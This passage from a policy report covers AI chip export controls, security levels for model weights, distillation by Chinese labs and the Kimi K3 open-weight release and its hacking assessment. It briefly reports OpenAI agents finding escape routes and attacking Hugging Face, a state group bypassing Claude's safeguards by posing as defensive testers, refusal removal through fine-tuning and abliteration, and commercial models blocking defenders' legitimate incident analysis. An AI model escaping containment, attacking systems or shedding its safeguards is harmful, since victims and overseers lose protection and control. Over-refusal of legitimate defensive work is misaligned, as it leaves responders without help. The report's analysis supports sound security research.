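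DeepSeek trained V3 with about 15% of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly two years earlier. DeepSeek still built R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on V3. Using so little compute is consistent with a shortage of chips, though a company with plenty of chips might also choose to do so. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all used Blackwell chips for their latest models. Even if he is right, that would not prove smuggling, because the companies may have rented the chips.

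The largest known smuggling investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, which would have bought roughly 150,000 H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China, and no public evidence establishes how many, if any, ended up there. The 150,000 figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what one buyer could have diverted.

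The case also shows how slowly enforcement can move. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police. In November 2026, critics were still faulting the department for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

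### Checking where chips are

Paperwork is a weak defence against smuggling because a false declaration looks much like a true one. Singapore investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia had gone on to another country. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number in a central registry, recording each change of owner and sending auditors to check a random sample. An owner who had sold chips to a smuggler would risk being asked for chips they no longer had. The American government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, a cruder method that stops working once someone finds the tracker.

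Chips could also prove their own location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check cannot give an exact location, but with several servers it could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was no longer there.

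The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require security features in the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill and calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). Its members would bear the cost, but MIRI's researchers, who want such features, also found no working prototype. A trial on a few thousand exported chips would do more than further debate to show whether the mechanisms work.

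A government that wanted to restrict China's computing power would need both location checks and customer checks. A location check will correctly place a chip in a Malaysian data centre even if a company in Shanghai is using it over the internet. Checking the data centre's customers will not catch a smuggler who uses false papers to divert chips before they arrive.

### What chip controls can and cannot do

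Toner argues that chip controls work best when the target is frontier development. It is hard to assemble a cluster for the largest training runs from smuggled hardware or small rental contracts, and the controls can make such runs slower and more expensive without stopping every chip. They also tighten over time in one respect, because Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits while the rest of the world upgrades.

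The controls do not slow frontier development itself. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because demand already exceeded supply. If she is right, the chips that Chinese customers cannot use will go to other buyers, quite possibly the American companies that are furthest ahead. Someone who fears the most advanced models more than their spread would gain nothing from this, except perhaps the lead that Amodei hoped American companies would use to work on safety.

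The controls do almost nothing to stop a small group with a downloaded model. Eight H100s in one server have a combined TPP of about 127,000, around 1% of the new threshold. A terrorist group could rent that server from an ordinary cloud provider. The rule would not apply unless the group were a company from a listed country, and even then the server would be far below the limit. The customer checks would not help either, because they screen for Chinese ownership and not for dangerous uses. A group that wanted to run hundreds of copies of a model would need more chips, but it could still stay well below the threshold of about 758 H100s.

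BIS could lower the threshold to eight chips, but it would then have to track the customers of nearly every cloud company in the world. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came closer to addressing this danger, but it exempted any model whose developer published the weights. Chip controls can delay a Chinese developer's training of a dangerous open-weight model, but they give little protection once the developer has published the weights.

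### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang argued for years that keeping Nvidia out of China would help its Chinese competitors. The reasoning is plausible. A Chinese company that cannot rely on American chips has to buy local ones, which gives local chipmakers money and experience. It also gives programmers a reason to write software for local chips, and a lack of software is a major obstacle for any rival to Nvidia. If China eventually made enough good chips of its own, the United States could no longer limit China's supply or verify a treaty such as MIRI's through a few foreign suppliers.

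Events in 2026 give this argument some support. James reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by August, and Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on the United States. China's foreign ministry called the remote-access rule economic coercion, and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Each new US restriction makes it easier for Chinese officials to argue that American supplies are unreliable.

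However, a large market share is weak evidence of high output, since local companies can dominate a market in which their main competitor can hardly sell. Chinese companies were still looking for Nvidia chips abroad in November, which suggests that domestic chips were too few, too weak or both. The controls also make it harder for China to manufacture chips. The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted chipmaking equipment, the 2024 rule added restrictions on memory, and the 2026 rule makes it harder to use foreign factories. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese alternatives, but the equipment controls limit how many of them Chinese factories can produce.

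The H200 episode is also evidence against Huang's proposed remedy. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing refused most of the chips, so selling more would probably not have kept China dependent on Nvidia. Beijing may have refused them only because years of controls had made it wary of relying on American suppliers, but in that case lifting the controls now would not undo the damage. It would give Chinese developers more computing power for as long as Beijing accepted the chips, while China kept building its own industry.

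## Protecting model weights from theft and imitation

Anyone who copies the weights of a finished model can use it without the enormous computing cluster that trained it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also quotes an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to the report, the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

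RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees or breaking in with weapons, and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each one. Hendrycks and several later standards use the five security levels from this work.

### RAND's five security levels

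RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The categories describe operations rather than organisations. A leading intelligence agency might run more than 100 standard operations a year, but even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one category of attack and includes all the measures of the lower levels.

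| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
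| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, only the most trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 up, a company has to assume the attacker already works there or knows of a flaw nobody else has found. At SL4, it can no longer rely on software alone at the most critical points and must build restrictions into hardware.

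Hardware can, for example, slow the theft of weights by limiting how fast data leaves a system. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. If a device capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second (an invented figure), the company could still send about 330 answers of three kilobytes every second, but a thief would need more than 11 days to remove one terabyte. A popular service would need a much higher limit, which would also let a thief remove the weights faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to those users.

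They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Engineers have since begun to work out the details. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt at a full set of requirements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center for running models, which a government or company could build today with proven technology. It would have limited outside connections, restricted physical access and software that stays fixed, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could therefore probably protect a model for its own use well before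 a company could protect one that it updates often and serves to millions of people.

### What outsiders know about the laboratories' security

Outsiders cannot easily tell which security level the leading laboratories meet. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that this information is not publicly stated anywhere and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. The speaker names no company, but one that allowed this would fail SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

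In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that most frontier developers "might already" use the kind of measures the lower levels require. This is an informed guess rather than the result of an inspection.

In their safety policies, the companies promise stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND observed in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Amodei and Altman have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could in principle report on security too.

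OpenAI has reported more about its own weaknesses than companies usually do, including the escape routes its agents found during the September pause. That exercise was about containing agents, but a hacker trying to steal weights would also look for a route from a research network to the internet.

Independent checks have covered much less. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI examined whether the company could monitor its agents, not whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the least secure company matters most. A government that wanted to rely on weight security would need each company tested against a stated security level, with enough results published for others to compare companies.

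### Security against terrorists and against superpowers

Hendrycks distinguishes terrorist-proof from superpower-proof security. He puts protection against non-state attackers and insiders at SL3 or SL4 and protection against states at SL5. He accepts that SL5 would have benefits but calls it a "remarkably daunting task" and considers it much less crucial than terrorist-proof security. RAND's definitions partly support his classification, since SL3 already covers well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.

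Security that can keep out terrorists may be enough to stop a small group from obtaining a model that could help it build a weapon, but it is not enough to preserve an American lead over China. If Chinese intelligence copied the weights soon after training ended, most of that lead would disappear, along with the time for safety work that Amodei hoped it would provide. China would no longer have to train the model itself, though export controls would still limit how many copies it could run at once.

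Even a well-defended company would probably lose its model weights to a state that kept trying to steal them. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warned that repeated attempts raise the total risk. If, hypothetically, each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

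Theft by a state could also defeat the narrower aim of stopping terrorists. The agency that stole the weights might guard them badly or pass them to an ally, or one of its staff might sell them. Hendrycks would reply that every great power has its own reasons to keep such a model from terrorists. They do, but they could still fail to keep it secret, as the United States did when it lost control of its intelligence agencies' hacking tools.

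### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer imitate a model without stealing its weights. The developer can collect the model's answers through hosted access, but it also needs a capable model of its own, called the student, and chips to train the student on those answers. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

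RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes, but most of its measures protect files and networks, which a distiller doesn't need to break into. One exception is the SL3 limit on requests per set of credentials, which a company can get around by opening more accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

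In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. It says the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its open-weight model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This fits the claim about Kimi K3, though the agencies may have got their information from Anthropic.

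The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much they gained from it. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges with Claude would total 16 billion tokens, or roughly 64 gigabytes of text. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, more than 150 times as much. Distilled answers could hardly replace that early training, but they could be very useful in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

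The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The discrepancy does not refute the general accusation, for which Anthropic claims separate evidence from network addresses and account records.

China's Commerce Ministry called the U.S. accusation of "industrial-scale" AI distillation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according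 to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, which also reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions.

The charge of double standards has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. However, anyone may download Kimi K2.5, whereas Anthropic alleges that fraudulent accounts were used and its regional restrictions evaded. The ministry defends distillation as a technique but does not address that allegation.

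### How much capability distillation transfers

Published results vary widely, partly because the experiments use small student models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters (individual weights) on the reasoning of three commercial models. The student solved between 52% and 55% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 3% for a version trained only on questions and final answers. The gain was much smaller on MATH, a harder test, where the student scored between 12% and 16%, up from 11%.

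In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), student models improved by an average of only 2 to 5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. They started at about 26%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested one distillation method on students of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 4.3 points on a competition mathematics test, while one with 8 billion lost a point. The test was not too easy for the larger students, which still had plenty of room to improve.

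None of these experiments resembles a large company using millions of answers to improve a model close to the frontier. A larger student model may learn more from difficult examples, but it may also have little left to learn from the answers. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry depends on such campaigns.

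Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer can leave refusals out of the training data. But safeguards also limit what a distiller can collect. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, its answers contain no direct examples of that skill for the student model to copy. General ability in biology or programming may still transfer, and the student's developer could then train it further. Distillation therefore seems to threaten a company's commercial lead more than control over the most dangerous knowledge, at least while the safeguards work.

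Distillation also complicates the case for letting the frontier advance while restricting who benefits. Each time a company releases a better model through hosted access, it gives its competitors better answers to train on. A frontier pause would stop those improvements, although competitors could still catch up by training on the answers of existing models.

### Attempts to stop distillation

The American agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and share what they find with one another. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the answers are less useful for training. The risk is that a company will wrongly suspect an honest customer and give them worse answers without telling them.

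Bans alone do not keep a determined customer out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Identity checks would make this harder. However, developers trying to distill a model can also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware points out, so they never have to contact the American company.

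Companies could hide their models' reasoning and show only a summary or the final answer. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learns less from summaries than from full reasoning, but they still help it noticeably. Hiding more would also make it harder for customers to check the model's work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes distillation defences as being at an early stage and proposes testing them against attackers with a stated number of requests and distinct questions. Such tests would be useful because a defence that stops an attacker with one account may fail against a company with thousands. For now, these measures are more likely to make distillation slower and more expensive than to stop it.

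### Knowledge carried by staff and papers

A competitor can also learn how a model was made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They identify 44 ways these insights can leak, some of which involve no hacking. Employees may reveal a method at a conference or in casual conversation, or take it with them when they change jobs. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to overhear, including the attention mechanism central to the transformer.

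Stolen weights and stolen methods help different people. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method, which can then improve every model they build. Most terrorist groups could do little with a new way of training frontier models, but a rival state or company could do a great deal. Techniques for improving a finished model are an exception because they are often cheap enough for a small group to apply to an open-weight model.

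Keeping methods secret could partly answer Toner's objection that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, because costs fall partly through methods that outsiders learn from papers and people. If secrecy slowed the fall from threefold a year, the slowest rate considered above, to twofold, the cost of a $1 billion capability would take about ten years to drop to $1 million, instead of 6.3.

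The twofold rate is only an illustration. It would be hard to achieve because outsiders would continue to make their own discoveries and every leading developer would have to keep its methods private. DeepSeek has published technical reports on V3 and R1, which American companies can read as easily as Chinese ones. An agreement among American companies to stop publishing would not stop DeepSeek from doing so, and it would deprive academic researchers of the work they use to study AI safety.

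### The costs of tighter security

The lower security levels add little burden for a well-run company, since they consist largely of ordinary good practice. SL4 slows work and inconveniences staff much more. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Protecting methods at a similar level would interfere even more with daily work, because the company would have to restrict conversations as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention isolated offices, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work.

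Vetting would be especially disruptive in American AI companies. Hendrycks points out that many of their researchers have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. He concludes that protection against superpowers would seriously harm American competitiveness. A supporter of a frontier pause might welcome the delay, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, as would one that paused alone.

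Tighter security would limit outside scrutiny in some ways and increase it in others. Each evaluator Amodei wants to admit would be another possible source of leaks, and RAND's SL4 measures include preventing third-party access. But from SL3 onwards, RAND requires elite outside teams to test a company's defences, with access to its designs and code. Evaluators could also study a model through software that does not let them copy the weights, so security is a weak reason to refuse them entirely.

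Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting methods. If a company divides a project so that few people know all of it, a single spy or departing employee can reveal only a part. But fewer employees could then recognise that the whole project had become dangerous. This would weaken internal dissent and make a treaty like MIRI's harder to verify, since Scher relies heavily on whistleblowers to expose covert work.

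Tighter security would also concentrate control over advanced AI. Large companies can afford isolated data centres and specialist security staff more easily than small ones, and reaching SL5 would probably require the remaining companies to work closely with their own government's security agencies. That might keep a dangerous model from foreign spies and terrorists, but not from the government. RAND designed its security levels mainly for foreign attackers, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

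## The release of Kimi K3 and the case for limits on open weights

Security measures cannot protect weights that their owner chooses to publish. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, announced its Kimi K3 model and opened hosted access to it. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. In the eleven days between, while the company could still have kept the weights private, the British and American governments published the results of a joint test of how well the model could hack.

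K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, but ahead of the other models in the comparison. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5, against 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot measured K3's score itself, but the test's public leaderboard lists almost the same score.

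### What the joint assessment found

AISI worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, the model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark has 41 such tasks and gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash or gaining access to its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The other test is "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to take over.

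| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Most capable US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 also took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

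K3 was thus close to the best American models at programming but far behind them at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense, because safeguards limit what a distiller can collect.

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for an attacker without special access, K3's disadvantage is smaller than it appears in the table. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical summary of the model, gives an idea of how often safeguards intervene. On an 80-task coding test that included some security work, Fable 5 refused 14 tasks or passed them to a weaker model, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

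The results are also preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, a narrow sample of 41 flaws in one piece of software. If the tasks were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 7% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all of them. One takeover in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

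K3's success in "The Last Ones", like Mythos Preview's, shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gives it initial access. UK AISI and CAISI add that the simulation deliberately includes a route to full control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that AI-assisted campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. K3 is therefore probably a greater danger to a dentist's office or a small town's water company than to a bank. But an attacker can run a downloaded model repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%, unless early failures alerted the victim.

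### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the frontier. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model whose results an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

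AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also warns that the lag does not show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and that the result applies only to hacking. That last point matters for the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors to ban the release of models with an expert virologist's skill, because a short lag in hacking does not show that open models are equally close behind in biology.

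K3's results are the first, partial evidence about the April jump. On average, K3 got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.6 had, which suggests a lag of five months. But no model, open or closed, had completed the simulation before April, and by late July anyone could download one that had completed it once. Toner's adaptation buffer lasted less than four months if that first success marks its end, but it had not ended when K3 came out if the standard is reliable success or arbitrary code execution in Chrome.

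Cost also affects how widely capabilities spread. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was weaker than the others on these attacks, but someone could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Adam Hadley, who directs the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the developer of a hosted model can still restrict or withdraw it. If Moonshot deleted K3 from every site it controls, existing copies would keep working.

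Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing, but Anthropic noticed the campaign because it ran through Anthropic's own service. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer could not have seen what it was doing.

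The safeguards built into the weights are mostly the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. A user can remove this by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on selected examples. A technique called abliteration takes even fewer resources. It finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Often neither method is necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again.

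Weak refusals may deter casual users who lack the skill or patience to remove them, until a skilled person publishes a copy without the refusals. Casual users then only have to find that copy. A test of an open model should therefore measure what it can do after someone has tried to make it harmful. OpenAI tested its open gpt-oss models this way before releasing them in 2025.

Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer, because prompts cannot extract information that a model never learned. Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training and said it aims not to release open weights that push the absolute frontier of cyber capability. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test,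 compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. No outsider had verified the figures.

On those numbers, the filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, so the filtering did not make the new model safer than the old one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so K3's hacking knowledge probably remained. Other developers can also train K3 further, without the filter. The July assessment measured one version of K3, and three months later Moonshot had a stronger model built on the same base. This supports the warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that a test before release can understate what the weights will eventually make possible.

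Moonshot's stated aim also uses a doubtful baseline. An open model can stay far below the absolute frontier and still help an attacker who has no unmonitored access to anything better. For that attacker, the relevant baseline is the best model already available for download, which K3 clearly surpassed.

### What the law could reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is just before publication, when a government could require developers to test a model after hostile fine-tuning and to get permission to release it if it exceeded a certain level of danger. The United States has no such rule and has officially supported open models since July 2025.

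An American rule would also not cover the models that matter most at present. Chinese companies publish K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro outside American jurisdiction. Only China can require Moonshot to ask permission before publishing a model, and it proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology in October 2026.

After publication, a government could still act against the companies that distribute or run the model. It could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take K3 down. This would inconvenience casual users, but Moonshot also distributes the model through ModelScope, a Chinese site, and people who already have the file could share it.

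For K3, companies that run open models for paying customers are a better target because the model is so large. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, so most individuals will have to use it on somebody else's servers. A law could require the owners of those servers to check identities and monitor for attacks, as a closed developer does. Some customers would move to providers in countries without such a law, but switching would take effort.

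However, the 64 chips are a recommendation for efficient service, not a minimum. Eight Nvidia B300 chips, the usual number in one server, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the weights. A criminal gang could rent or buy such a server, and a state certainly could. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would not prevent this, since even 64 B300s have a combined TPP of about 3.5 million, less than a third of the rule's threshold. Later developers will probably also fit K3's abilities into smaller models, which would weaken this chokepoint, as Toner's argument implies.

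Another option is to make developers liable for misuse of the weights they publish. A developer may gain users and prestige from a release while other people are harmed by misuse. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access after rivals begin to host K3. Moonshot therefore has a commercial reason to release, and without liability it has little financial reason to consider the harm. But liability works only against a developer that victims can sue, and a hospital in Ohio would have trouble suing a company in Beijing.

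### The case for open release

An industry letter in July 2026 opposed limits on open weights. One of the strongest arguments for that position is that open weights give customers independence. A customer who downloads a model can keep sensitive data in-house, adapt the model to unusual work and rely on it not to change. Hosted models offer no such assurance. In June 2026, businesses in allied countries lost access to two Anthropic models when an American licence order led the company to switch them off worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one of several hedges for countries that cannot build frontier models themselves, but add that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume. A country that relies on K3 can keep its copy permanently, but it still depends on Chinese companies and the Chinese government for the next version.

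Safeguards meant for attackers can obstruct a victim during an emergency, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's agents attacked it. To work out what had happened, its staff needed AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because it looked like an attack. They then finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence in house. The company didn't name the commercial models, and nobody has measured how often this happens to defenders.

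This need does not always require public release. A closed developer could give trusted emergency teams a model to host on their own servers, or offer a mode with fewer refusals to responders whose identity it has checked. Large organisations could arrange either in advance, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably could not, and attackers can do a lot of damage through such software.

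Open weights also let outsiders examine a model directly. AISI says some safety research needs this access, including work by its own staff. But someone who has the weights may not know what data the developer used or how it trained the model, so a buyer cannot fully audit K3 either. Most of the research benefit would also survive if a rule limited the weights of the most dangerous models to approved researchers and left weaker models open to everyone.

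The argument about displacement is harder to answer. If American companies stopped releasing open models, users who wanted one would turn to Chinese models, over which American regulators have even less influence. The leading open models in the 2026 tests were already Chinese, so a US-only ban would give up American influence over this market and prevent very little misuse. The argument is much weaker if China restricts releases too, and Moonshot's precautions with K3.1 Pro suggest that Chinese developers feel some pressure to do so.

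### Who gains from a release

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of these trade-offs. Its central idea is that withholding an AI model affects only people who cannot get something equally useful elsewhere. Commey calls such an alternative a substitute, which can be a stolen copy, a distilled imitation, a foreign release or a model the person builds independently.

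Suppose an actor acquires a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The chance that the actor still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* to that actor, releasing it today adds, at that date:

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

Release helps an actor to the extent that the actor would otherwise still be waiting for the capability. For illustration, Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The average wait is 1/*λ*, or about 13 months for the adversaries and 17 months for the defenders. Commey treats the rate for opportunists, who are attackers with few resources, as close to zero. The table shows what release adds for each group, as a share of the capability's full value to that group.

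| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

After one year, release has added more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because a larger share of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. This is the best version of the claim that secrecy hurts the wrong people, but it assumes the model is about equally useful to both groups. With these rates, the one-year result reverses if the model is more than 1.28 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders.

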